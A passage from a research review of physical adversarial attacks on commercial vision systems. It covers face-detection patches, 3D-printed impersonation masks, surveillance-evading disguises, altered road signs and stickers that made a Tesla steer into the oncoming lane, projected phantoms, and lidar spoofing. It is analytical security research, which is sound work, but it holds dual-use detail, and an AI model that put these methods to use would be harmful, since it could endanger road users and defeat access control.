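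Ma and colleagues compared a bare face, a face with random patches and a face with the computed patches. The random patches served as a control because they covered just as much skin as the computed ones. They report that, on all these products, the detector found the bare face and the face with random patches but missed the one with computed patches. Alipay prompted the user to blink, as part of its liveness check, when his face was bare, and to adjust the angle of his face when it had random patches. With the computed patches, the app displayed a message that it had detected no face. On the surveillance camera, the attack also disabled a health check, because the temperature sensor stopped working when the detector found no face.

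These trials were demonstrations. Ma and colleagues call the results consistent across participants and conditions but give no success rate for any phone, app or camera, so it is unclear whether the surveillance camera was easier to fool than the laptop.

They did measure the attack's success rate on open detectors, using 200 photographs at each distance. It reached 97.5% at 60 centimetres. They also filmed a person moving his head and changing his expression in front of one detector, whose threshold they had set to the level of a typical commercial system. Without patches, the detector found the face in all 647 frames.

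| Distance | Frames with patches | Frames in which the detector found the face |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| 60 cm | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
| 90 cm | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |

The share of frames in which the attack failed thus grew tenfold over 60 centimetres. One such frame may be enough for a match, and at 90 centimetres this system would have had 19, although the patches might also have prevented a match.

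Tests on six newer open detectors gave similar results. For three of them, confidence in the patched face rose steadily with distance. For the other three, it fell between 30 and 60 centimetres and rose again by 90. Ma and colleagues suspect that the camera captures less of the pattern from further away, and that some detectors lose more of it when they shrink the image. A camera on a ceiling or lamp post is several metres from the people it films, far outside the range they tested.

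The patches worked better in near-darkness because the detectors were less confident there, even when shown a bare face. YOLO8Face and DBFace partly resisted the patches in good light but failed in the dark. UltraFace could not detect even bare faces in the dark, so no attack was needed.

The patches hid the face from the iPhone's camera app but failed against one closed function, Face ID, which unlocks the same phone. Face ID projects infrared dots onto the face to estimate its three-dimensional shape, which a flat print barely changes. Ma and colleagues report that they "subverted" unlocking on the other three phones, which relied on an ordinary camera. Since the patches hide a face and don't imitate one, this presumably means that the phones failed to unlock for their owners. It is not evidence that a stranger could have opened them.

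Anyone standing nearby would notice the patches, but an attacker at an unattended entrance may care more about whether the attack is cheap and reliable. Researchers have often judged such attacks by how little people notice them, whereas Ma and colleagues deliberately put success before concealment. They also worked a pattern into the decoration of a medical mask, and the pattern lost only a little of its effect on one open detector.

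### Printed masks, matching and liveness

Yang and colleagues took on the harder task of getting a system both to recognise an attacker as a chosen other person and to accept the face as live. A flat print often fails the liveness check because a depth sensor can detect that it lacks the shape of a face, and because it looks different from skin in infrared. The team therefore 3D-printed partial masks in colour and attached them to volunteers' faces.

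A computer model of a face consists of thousands of small triangles. If the search for a good mask can move each corner and change each colour separately, it tends to find odd surfaces that fool only the surrogate model. Yang and colleagues instead searched through the settings of a statistical face model, which describes any face's shape and colouring with a couple of hundred numbers. The resulting mask is always a plausible piece of a face, so it can resemble the victim only through facial features, which other recognisers probably respond to as well.

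The researchers first tested the masks digitally on 400 pairs of faces, using ArcFace, an open recogniser, as the surrogate. With the mask shape that they later printed, impersonation worked on a commercial service in 87% of pairs, compared with 75% when the search could move every triangle freely and 36% for the better of two flat methods. Three other open recognisers accepted between 82% and 95% of the masks, so the closed service was about as easy to fool as models that anyone can download. Attacks on speech recognition, by contrast, often failed to transfer even between two copies of one system.

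For the physical tests, the team printed masks for 50 attacker-victim pairs. They used the matching services of Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, and four commercial liveness services, but did not reveal which result belonged to which company.

| Closed target | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Matching service 1 | Mean similarity 22 | Mean similarity 82 |
| Matching service 2 | Mean similarity 9 | Mean similarity 84 |
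| Matching service 3 | Mean similarity 24 | Mean similarity 75 |
| Four liveness services | Not reported | 41 to 48 of 50 accepted as live |
| Device 1 | Not reported | 23 of 50 accepted |
| Devices 2, 3 and 4 | Not reported | 6, 7 and 3 of 10 accepted |

The average similarity percentages show a large effect, but they do not show how many pairs would have passed a given threshold, and each company may scale its scores differently. The liveness results also need some care, because the services received pictures of a living person with part of his face covered. A service had to recognise the printed part as artificial, whereas with a photograph or a screen the whole face is false.

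The four devices, two phones and two automated access control systems, are the strongest evidence because each used several sensors and combined matching with a liveness check. Yang and colleagues withheld the manufacturers' names. Over all four devices, 39 of 80 attempts succeeded. This rate is well below those for the liveness services, as one would expect if a mask has to pass both tests at once in front of a real sensor. The samples are too small to rank the devices. With three successes in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with seven in ten, from about 35% to 93%.

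The result also limits what one can conclude from Face ID's resistance to cheek patches. A depth sensor makes attacks with flat objects much harder, but a printed mask has depth. Criminals can also bypass the sensor by feeding false video into the software, as tax fraudsters in China did.

### MITRE's exercise

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One case in it is an exercise by MITRE's own AI Red Team, which attacks systems to test them. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, which summarises the case, the team carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service in 2020 to make its matching stage return a chosen wrong identity.

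Besides holding a pattern up to a camera, the team used ordinary intrusion techniques, including finding a valid account and running code through the service's programming interface. An attacker with an account can submit trial pictures and learn from the service's responses, so the exercise is closer to the query attacks on speech services than to Ma and colleagues' trials.

MITRE's heading *Physical Countermeasures* includes patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and lamps that disrupt the sensor. A disguise or a lamp may involve no adversarial example, so a case under this heading does not necessarily show a weakness specific to machine learning.

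### Disguises from a design workshop

People may be able to avoid face recognition without a computed pattern. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) asked six product designers how they would avoid being recognised, without discussing how the technology works. The project targeted face matching, but some disguises also stopped the software from finding a face.

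A two-hour workshop produced 120 ideas for disguises. In spring 2021 the researchers tested 50 of these on themselves, using mock-ups and the open software DeepFace. They counted a disguise as successful only if it worked with every combination of camera and model they tried, and 19 disguises met this standard. Most make-up failed, as did a mask with a false nose and mouth and the projection of another person's face. All the successful disguises hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose.

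The team developed the ideas into seven disguises for volunteers: three patterned snoods (tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face), goggles, glasses that emitted light and two hats that lit the wearer's face. They made some of these weaker than the mock-ups for comfort and safety. The glasses, for example, used visible light instead of ultraviolet or infrared. Petrelli and colleagues later called putting the product before the technology a mistake.

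Fourteen volunteers walked through a hall, along a corridor and up to a camera at face height, like those at passport gates. At that camera, both models tested identified every undisguised person. In the hall, where the camera was high in a corner, the better model's identification rate stayed above 70% only for bare faces and for one of the hats with its lights off. Glasses or a cap brought it below 70% even when switched off. The camera's position seems to have mattered as much as many of the disguises.

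The team ran the larger test in July 2023 at the gate because recognition worked best there. Thirty-nine people walked towards the camera, first undisguised and then in each disguise. If a disguise had lights, they walked once with them on and once with them off. The researchers ran the resulting 429 video clips through 54 configurations of the software. The database held one portrait of each participant, and the researchers took the identity that came up in most frames as the answer.

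In January 2024 they ran the same recordings through newer open models. They then added 3,000 strangers to the database and repeated the test with one of these models, QMagFace. The table shows how many of the 22 white participants, the largest group, each set-up identified correctly.

| Disguise | Older models, 39 people in database | QMagFace, 39 people | QMagFace, 3,000 strangers added |
|---|---|---|---|
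| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| First snood | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Second snood | 33% | 71% | 30% |
| Third snood | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat with white light on | 55% | 32% | 24% |

The first column favors the older models because it uses the best configuration for each disguise, while an operator would have to choose one for all of them. Even so, QMagFace did much better against the snoods. Its designers built it for difficult pictures, and it could evidently identify many people from the small part of the face that remained visible.

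The larger database restored much of the disguises' effect. It made almost no difference to bare faces, because their pictures lie close to the right portrait. A half-covered face matches its portrait less closely, so the right portrait may still be the nearest among 39, but a stranger's is probably nearer among 3,000. Laboratory tests with a small database can therefore underestimate how well a disguise would work against a long watchlist.

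The results for the nine participants from India and the eight from Nigeria are less certain. Petrelli and colleagues conclude that the hat with white light made black participants easier to recognise, but their figures for the best configurations don't show this. In 2023 accuracy was 88% without a disguise and 75% with the light on, a difference of one person out of eight.

A disguised person may also be mistaken for someone else, which in a real system could send the police after the wrong person. In the 2023 test, the software mistook white participants for one bearded Indian man 55 times in the single condition without a disguise and about 950 times across the ten conditions with one, an average of about 95 per disguised condition.

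Petrelli and colleagues used only open-source models so that images of the participants' faces would never leave their own computer. They had hoped to use surveillance cameras, but the system available to them was closed and they couldn't connect it to the recognition software, so they used a good USB camera. The study is realistic about how people move and what they might wear, but it did not test a commercial product.

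### Disguises and computed patterns

A disguise such as a snood hides part of the face, which leaves less to compare and should have some effect on any recogniser. It requires no knowledge of the model. A computed pattern adds misleading information and can leave the eyes, nose and mouth in view, but its success depends on the target having something in common with the models used to design it.

Two controls suggest that computing the pattern matters. Ma and colleagues' random patches covered the same part of the face as the computed ones but had no effect. In the laboratory tests of the designers' ideas, most of the make-up, a face mask and a projected face failed, although other researchers had reported success with computed versions of all three. Petrelli and colleagues infer that the computed versions worked because of the pattern, not the object that carried it. But two of their own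 uncomputed designs, a geometric make-up and a projection of dots, also deceived the software, so computation is not always necessary. Nobody in these studies tested computed and uncomputed designs on the same people and the same closed product.

The difference is much clearer for impersonation. A snood may make its wearer match somebody else in the database, but the wearer cannot choose whom. To open a particular person's phone, an attacker needs a likeness of that person, which Yang and colleagues' masks provided.

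Newer systems may also affect the two kinds of attack differently. A better recogniser can make more use of what a disguise leaves visible, as QMagFace did. A computed pattern may still work if the recogniser still relies on the features that the pattern disturbs. Ma and colleagues found that patches designed on older detectors still lowered the confidence of newer ones.

### From an unattended gate to a camera network

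Ma and Yang and their colleagues succeeded against products whose models they had never seen. Open face models are trained on a few large public collections and follow similar designs, and the makers of closed products may well have used the same data and similar designs. The makers don't disclose this, so it remains an inference, but the similar success rates on open recognisers and the commercial service fit it well.

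A fixed threshold also helps impersonators, because a system that accepts a similarity score of 80 accepts it from a mask as well as from a face. Raising the threshold would stop some masks but lock out more legitimate users. On a watchlist camera, the operator would instead have to lower the threshold to catch more people in disguise, which would also raise more false alarms. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 police test in London in which a commercial system identified 89% of the people it was looking for, with an estimated false alarm rate of 0.017% for a watchlist of 10,000. That rate would mean 17 false alarms for every 100,000 passers-by, and a threshold low enough to match half-covered faces would produce more.

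In nearly all these experiments, nobody was guarding the entrance. Ma and colleagues concentrated on unattended systems and acknowledge that a person at a border checkpoint might notice the patches. A guard would probably also question someone wearing a printed mask. Other staff only review alerts. In Britain, a police officer checks a match before anyone acts on it, which can catch an impersonation or a mistaken identity. This check is important, since only eight of the 42 matches in a 2018 police trial were correct. But a successful hiding or dodging attack produces no alert for the officer to check.

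A person crossing a station may also pass several cameras at different heights and in different light, which gives the network more than one chance to recognise them. These studies tested single cameras, mostly within a metre or at a gate. Petrelli and colleagues' results from the hall and corridor suggest that any one camera in a network may perform poorly even without an attack. Single-camera results don't show how often a disguised person would get past all the cameras, and the cameras' failures are unlikely to be independent if they all run the same model.

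An operator who keeps footage can also analyse it again later, and may then identify someone whom the cameras missed on the day. Petrelli and colleagues obtained their better results in 2024 this way, from videos they had made in 2023.

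## Tests on individual production cars

Each trial of an altered sign or road marking requires driving a car past it on a road without other traffic, so most teams have tested only one car, or two models that share a camera. These cars had driver assistance but were not self-driving.

### Printed speed limit signs

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. They worked for Harman International, which supplies electronics to carmakers. They did not name the car or its software version. They had no access to the recognition model and saw only its final reading, so they chose a transfer attack. Their surrogate models were two networks they had trained on photographs of German speed limit signs.

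The team first expected fewer than 5% of its attacks to transfer, so it would have had to print hundreds of full-size signs to find a few that worked. It couldn't screen them on the car in a laboratory, because the car recognised signs only while moving. Instead, the researchers displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a third network with a different design. They kept the roughly 100 signs that fooled this network in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. They chose which of these to print partly by how visible the changes were. They had restricted the changes to shades of grey, which people may take for wear or sun damage.

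Morgulis and colleagues then put altered and unaltered signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in different lane positions and at different times of day. In response to the altered signs, the car showed the correct limit, showed the limit the attack aimed for, showed nothing, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. The team counted the wrong limit and the minute-long failure as successes. By this count, about 40% of the printed signs worked, and did so on almost every lap.

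The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, and the rate for all 1,500 candidates was probably much lower. The figure also depends on what counts as success. When the car showed nothing, the team counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. But the car had still missed a real speed limit, which is the goal of a hiding attack. The researchers had not tried to cause the freeze, which may have come from a fault elsewhere in the software. They recorded what the system read, not whether the car would have changed its speed. Most of the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried five years later failed.

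### A Tesla's wipers and lane recognition

Tencent Keen Security Lab tested a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware version 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. With root access to the Autopilot computer, the team could replace a camera image before it reached the neural network and read the network's output scores. Keen called the network a black box because the team could not decipher some of the parts Tesla had compiled, and so could not calculate gradients. NIST's grey-box class fits the attack better, because inserting images and reading scores inside the car requires more than black-box access.

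Keen correctly points out that an attacker would not have to break into the victim's car, but the attacker would have to break into some car with the same software while designing the attack. Tesla's software release 2018.24 closed the security hole that the team had used.

The researchers began with the automatic wipers. Most cars detect rain with an optical sensor on the windscreen, but this Tesla used a neural network that gave each picture from a wide-angle camera a rain score between 0 and 1. To raise the score of a dry picture, the team created 50 random disturbances, had the car score each one, and moved them all towards the best results so far. This method, particle swarm optimisation, needs no gradients. Each evaluation took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need very many evaluations. The search raised one picture's score from 0.01 to 0.82 with changes that people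 could hardly see. When the team fed the altered picture to the car's computer, the wipers started at high speed.

An attacker cannot alter every pixel of a real street scene, so for the physical attack the team placed a screen in front of the car and repeated the search using patterns displayed on it. Fine speckled patterns had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve them. A coarser texture resembling water or stone started the wipers even though the car was dry.

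The team tried both a hiding and an appearing attack on lane recognition. In digital images, strong noise around the left lane line made the line disappear from the network's output, but weaker noise changed almost nothing. Patches on a real road also removed the line from the car's display. But even the smallest version that worked was so conspicuous that Keen thought a driver would certainly notice it, and the team concluded that lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack.

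The appearing attack needed much less alteration. Three tiny squares in a digital image were enough for the network to report a lane with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the real lane lines stop. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and steered towards the oncoming side. Keen does not report the car's speed or the number of runs, and Morgulis and colleagues noted at the time that nobody had demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions.

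Keen suspected that both results had the same cause. Real lane lines are often worn, broken or partly covered, and Tesla had probably trained the network on many such lines. In a simplified model, the network scores each possible line and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. A fresh line scores high, a worn one lower and bare asphalt lowest. To make the car follow worn lines, the manufacturer can lower the threshold or train the network to give weak evidence higher scores. Either change makes a fresh line harder to hide, because the attacker has to lower its score further. But it also makes a false line easier to create, because a few bright marks in a row may provide as much evidence as a badly worn line. A higher threshold would make false lines harder to create, but the car would lose its lane on old roads.

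The car could avoid this trade-off by using other evidence. Keen argued that it should have rejected a lane that led into oncoming traffic, whatever the markings looked like, but it steered using only the camera's lane recognition.

### The false lane at driving speed

Researchers from Keen and two universities later returned to the same model and software version. Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), wanted to find markings that the car would follow and a driver would overlook. They described each possible marking by physical measurements such as its length and position, drew it into the camera image and had the car's own network process the result. They then searched for the marking with the highest score:

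$$S(x)=\frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{marking}}(x)}$$

Here *x* is the list of measurements, *V*<sub>lane</sub> is the network's total confidence over all pixels of the false lane, and *V*<sub>marking</sub> is the total brightness the marking adds to the pixels it covers. A high score means that a faint marking produces a strong false lane. Brightness is only a rough measure of what a driver notices, since a faint line in an odd place may attract more attention than a bright one that looks like old paint.

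Jing and colleagues ran the search on images of five scenes, and the network reported a false lane in all of them. The attack worked best on clean ground with no other objects in view, where the best markings scored 579 and 563. On dirty ground among other objects, the best marking scored only 108, which means it had to be more visible for each unit of confidence.

On the road, the team used white stickers and recorded the network's output in 60 frames as the car approached. The false lane appeared in bright and dark conditions, but was weaker when the stickers lay at an angle to the direction of travel. In the final test, the car drove over a crossroads in automatic steering mode at an average of just over 40 km/h. It followed the false lane, moved 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane without human input. This run resolves the earlier doubt about real driving, at least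 for one crossroads.

Jing and colleagues also argued that a driver would have no time to react, because the swerve would take 0.918 seconds and published reaction times to unexpected events are 1.20 to 1.35 seconds. But to move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, a car that starts out driving straight ahead would need an average sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than the tyres of an ordinary car can normally provide. A car travels 10.2 metres in 0.918 seconds at 40 km/h, which would take it 5.1 metres sideways only if it were heading 30 degrees away from its lane from the start. At a firm but plausible 3 metres per second squared, the same sideways movement takes nearly two seconds. An attentive driver might then have time to take over, but would first have to notice that the car was leaving its lane.

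### An altered speed limit and the cruise control

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work on cameras made by Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance systems. The security company tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Tesla's first Autopilot hardware, which used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip.

The McAfee team started with a webcam and its own sign classifier, and designed stickers that made the classifier label a stop sign as an "added lane" sign. It then switched to speed limit signs, because cars of the time did not yet brake for stop signs. In the laboratory, one set of stickers made the classifier and three well-known image networks classify a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. When the team tested the cars with stickered signs, the display showed 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers one at a time to find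 out when the attack would stop working, but a single short piece of black tape was still enough.

That last result weakens the case as evidence for transfer attacks. If the car had shared the classifier's weakness, it would probably have needed most of the computed pattern, and perhaps have made the same error. Instead it seems to have misread a slightly altered 3 as an 8. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), Mobileye argued that a person might also read the sign as 85. McAfee replied, in effect, that many people who saw the sign had not realised it had been altered. Both may be right, since a driver who glances at the sign would know that 85 mph makes no sense on a local road, while the camera evidently accepted it.

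The misreading could affect the car's speed. On some of these Teslas, a driver who pulled the cruise control lever twice set the speed to the limit that the camera had read. With the altered sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review reported that both models sped up by 50 mph, but in McAfee's own account the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. The attack worked only with the first version of this cruise control function, and only if the driver pulled the lever twice. Fortune (2020) quoted Steve Povolny, one of the researchers, as saying that criminals were unlikely to use such attacks before cars became truly autonomous.

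McAfee also tried a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which read the sign correctly, though the team called this testing "very limited". The finding therefore applies to the EyeQ3 generation. Many cars with an EyeQ3 camera were still on the road, and their owners could not upgrade it. When McAfee published its results in February 2020, newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras and did not appear to read speed limit signs.

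### Projected people and half-second stop signs

Later that year, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues found in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) that a Tesla with the company's own vision system did react to stop signs, including images of them. They used a projector and a screen to show pictures of people and signs to a Tesla Model X with hardware versions 2.5 and 3. They also tested the Mobileye 630, a unit that warns the driver but does not control the car. An earlier study, *MobilBye* (2019), had used a drone to project signs in front of a Mobileye unit in a moving car.

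These are appearing attacks that need neither a computed pattern nor knowledge of the model. The detector correctly recognises the shape of a person or a stop sign but does not distinguish a picture from the real object. Its designers probably did not train it to do so.

In one test, the team projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. A pedestrian appeared on the car's display, and the car slowed to 14 mph by itself. In another, the team placed a television in the middle of a campus road to simulate a digital billboard and played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared briefly in one corner. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The researchers gave the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds in one account and 500 milliseconds in another.

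The team had separately measured how long a sign must be visible for the car to detect it. A screen 2 metres in front of the car showed a stop sign for between one and 24 frames of a 24-frame-per-second video, starting at a different point in each second. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The way the team built the videos gave the longer durations fewer trials. The one-frame sign appeared 24 times and the 24-frame sign only once, with about 100 appearances in total above 416 milliseconds. If the sign in the advertisement lasted 125 milliseconds, it was in the range where the car did not always detect it, so the demonstration's success depended partly on chance.

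The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a projected pedestrian because it has no depth. Nassi and colleagues believe that the car braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy. If it ignored every object that only the camera detected, it might hit a real pedestrian whom the radar had missed. As with worn lane lines, a preference for avoiding misses makes it easier for an attacker to create false detections.

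Jing and colleagues objected that projections work only in the dark and that drivers easily notice them. This is fair for a pedestrian projected onto the road, but less so for a sign shown for half a second in an advertisement, because a driver may notice the advertisement without seeing the sign.

### Flashing lights and a newer Tesla camera

Researchers have since filmed with newer car cameras, though without access to the models that process their images. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how flashing emergency lights affect the detection of cars. Sixteen Teslas with Autopilot engaged had crashed into parked emergency vehicles, and the team wanted to know whether the lights could have contributed.

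Researchers filmed a white car for 30 seconds through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The white car's blue and red emergency lights were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the rest. The researchers then ran four open-source object detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors identified the car with more than 90% confidence. With the lights on, the confidence of at least three of them fluctuated and repeatedly fell below 40%. In one pair of frames, it fell from 98% to 3%. The lights cause lens flare, which changes the car's brightness pattern from frame to frame. The effect was strongest in the dark and also appeared in footage from another maker's car and from five dashboard cameras with driver assistance.

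An attacker could use such lights to hide a car without computing a pattern. But the only Tesla component in this experiment was the camera, and Feldman and colleagues say that Tesla's detector may behave differently. Their results are therefore model-level evidence about open detectors. The results don't establish why the 16 cars crashed, especially since investigators named driver distraction as a primary cause.

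### Interference with lidar

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker's laser can add false reflections or suppress real ones. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks added a few hundred false points to a scan, while the strongest removal attack can erase almost every point across an angle of 80 degrees. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable signature, which makes it harder to add a convincing false object. Removal is easier because, as *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains, a rapid series of pulses can suppress reflections without matching the sensor's timing. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that keeps a laser on the lidar of a moving vehicle, and used it against one travelling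 at 60 km/h. One version also works on lidars that give their pulses a signature, provided the attacker knows something about the scan timing. They tested removal on a complete vehicle running driving software, a research vehicle with the open-source program Autoware, at 5 km/h on a private road at night.

Lidar can also be attacked without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes hiding an object from a commercial lidar with radio-frequency interference from an antenna, on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h, and *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes mirrors that add or remove objects. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues used a laser to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, even in cities and buildings, where many distinctive surfaces normally help the estimate. They also found that motion sensors, which most such vehicles already carry, can reveal the attack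 and limit the error. According to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, an object missing from the lidar data can lead to a collision only if the car gives lidar more weight than its other sensors when it combines their data.

### Runs, speeds and drivers

A single production car that swerves, brakes or accelerates in response to an attack is enough to show that such attacks work on more than laboratory models. It is much weaker evidence of the risk on the road, partly because most of the teams described very few runs.

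| Test | What the team could see when designing the attack | Speed of the car | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed speed limit signs (2019) | Surrogate models only | 30 to 70 km/h | Several laps |
| False lane, Keen (2019) | Scores from the car's network | Not given | Not given |
| Altered 35 mph sign (2020) | Own classifier, then the car's display | Rising until the driver braked | Repeated tests |
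| Projected pedestrian (2020) | The car's display | 29 km/h | One described |
| Stop sign in an advertisement (2020) | The car's display | Not given | One described |
| False lane at a crossroads (2021) | Scores from the car's network | Just over 40 km/h | One described |

One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. Even that range may be unreliable, because a team can adjust its stickers, lighting and location until something works and then film it. The printed signs are the best evidence of how often these attacks work, because Morgulis and colleagues also reported the 60% that failed.

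The results are also hard to generalize to other cars. The two false-lane studies used the same model with the same software, so the second confirms the first but does not show that another car would react the same way. McAfee's comparison with a 2020 camera suggests that one hardware generation can determine whether an attack works, and Tesla has replaced the computer and much of the software since the lane tests.

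At higher speeds, the camera has less time to see a sticker or a projected figure, which should make some attacks fail, but the driver also has less time to correct an error. None of these tests measured how a driver would respond. The people at the wheel knew about the attack and let the car react for as long as it was safe. A driver who didn't know might brake at once or might not be watching the road.

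## Measurement across several car models

A successful attack on one car is weak evidence of how many other cars would fail in the same way. To test whether any published sticker attack works on commercial cars in general, Wang and colleagues made one set of altered signs and drove several cars past them.

### Three attacks, four cars

Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks. According to them, only three earlier studies had shown a physical hiding attack transferring to a model other than the one it was designed on, so they chose the attacks from those studies. These were RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). Because these attacks had the best record, their failures are more informative than those of an arbitrary selection.

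Each attack needs a surrogate model, and the team used two open detectors for this. YOLOv5 finds and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the picture and then labels them. Combining the three attacks with the two surrogates gave six sticker designs for each kind of sign.

The team used a stop sign, a 25 mph speed limit sign and four car models from 2023 and 2024. They tested 30 of the 48 possible combinations of six designs, two signs and four cars. This corresponds to five pairings of car and sign, presumably because some of the cars recognise only one of the signs. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, using a light meter to keep conditions similar. An attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign correctly.

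Two combinations hid a stop sign from one of the cars, an overall success rate of 6.67%. No design kept the 25 mph sign off any car's display. In 2022, Jia and colleagues reported that a 2021 car, which recognised only speed limit signs, failed to show a limit of 40 after passing their altered sign. That success did not carry over to the newer cars.

The original papers on the three attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%, far above the later 6.67%. The two averages measure different things, since the earlier one is based on open research models judged on separate video frames and the later one on what a finished product displayed after a whole approach.

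The low average also understates the risk to owners of the car that failed. Two of the six designs hid the stop sign from it every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable to transfer attacks than research models.

### The memory test

The team discovered the spatial memorisation described earlier while investigating the gap between products and research models. The researchers showed a sign to a waiting car for one to three seconds, then hid it for 60 seconds. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the end, far longer than the few frames that ordinary object tracking can bridge.

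The manufacturers probably designed this memory for everyday driving, not for attacks. A lorry can block the view of a stop sign, and the sign leaves the camera's field of view as the car draws level. A car that did not store the sign might then fail to stop. The car in Jia and colleagues' 2021 study displayed a speed limit only after it had passed the sign, so it too must have stored the reading for at least a moment.

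A design that reduces missed detections also gives false detections more influence, as with the worn lane lines and the projected pedestrian. A memory of detected signs might help explain how a stop sign shown for a fraction of a second in an advertisement could stop a Tesla in 2020, although nobody has tested whether that car had one.

### System-level metrics

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of memory with a hypothetical attack that never works in the first half of a car's approach to a sign and always works in the second. Its success rate over all the frames is 50%. If it is a hiding attack, the car detects and stores the real sign during the first half, and nothing later removes it, so the success rate on the dashboard is 0%. If it is an appearing attack, the car stores the false sign during the second half, and the success rate on the dashboard is 100%.

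To cover less extreme cases, the team designed metrics that estimate system-level success from model-level results. The method divides the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to store a sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, and an appearing attack in at least one. In simplified notation:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j\qquad\quad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)\qquad\quad m\approx\frac{d}{v\,t}$$

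Here *d* is the distance over which the car could recognise the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest time in which the car can store a sign, so *m* is the number of stretches. In stretch *j*, the attack hides the real sign with probability *h*<sub>*j*</sub> and produces a false one with probability *a*<sub>*j*</sub>.

If both attacks have the same chance of success in each stretch, the hiding attack is therefore never the easier of the two. *P*<sub>hide</sub> is a product of numbers between 0 and 1, so it is at most the success rate in the worst stretch, while *P*<sub>appear</sub> is at least the success rate in the best stretch. The two probabilities are equal only if there is a single stretch, or if the attack always works or never does.

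Wang and colleagues give an example in which the gap is at least 93.8 percentage points. Five stretches with a 50% chance of success in each are enough to produce a gap this large, because the hiding attack then succeeds 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%.

The next table is a worked illustration, not a measurement. It assumes that the car has ten chances to store a sign and that their outcomes are independent.

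| Success rate at each moment | Real sign stays hidden throughout | False sign is stored at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically never | 10% |
| 10% | Practically never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Practically always |
| 99% | 90% | Practically always |

If a drive consists of ten independent moments, stickers that work 90% of the time at each moment hide the sign throughout only about one drive in three (0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35). A false sign needs to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds on about two drives in three (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65).

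On a real approach, each moment resembles the last, because the sticker, the light and the camera are the same and the car has moved only a little. If the results at all ten moments always agreed, memory would make no difference, and the 90% attack would hide the sign on 90% of drives. The true figure for such an attack probably lies between 35% and 90%, and for the 10% false sign between 10% and 65%. Memory's effect gets smaller as the results become less independent, but its direction stays the same.

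### Earlier results under the new metrics

Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of published attacks using the metrics. Average success fell from about 56% to about 7% for white-box hiding attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the model. For hiding attacks transferred between open models, the system-level rate was about 13%. A white-box attack should do at least as well as the same attack after transfer, so the 7% and 13% figures presumably cover different sets of attacks.

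An improvement to an attack can also help much less at the system level than at the model level. In one case, a design feature raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points at the model level but by only about 1 point at the system level. Under the table's assumptions, if an attack's success rate at each of ten moments rises from 40% to 60%, the chance of hiding the sign throughout rises only from about 0.01% to 0.6%.

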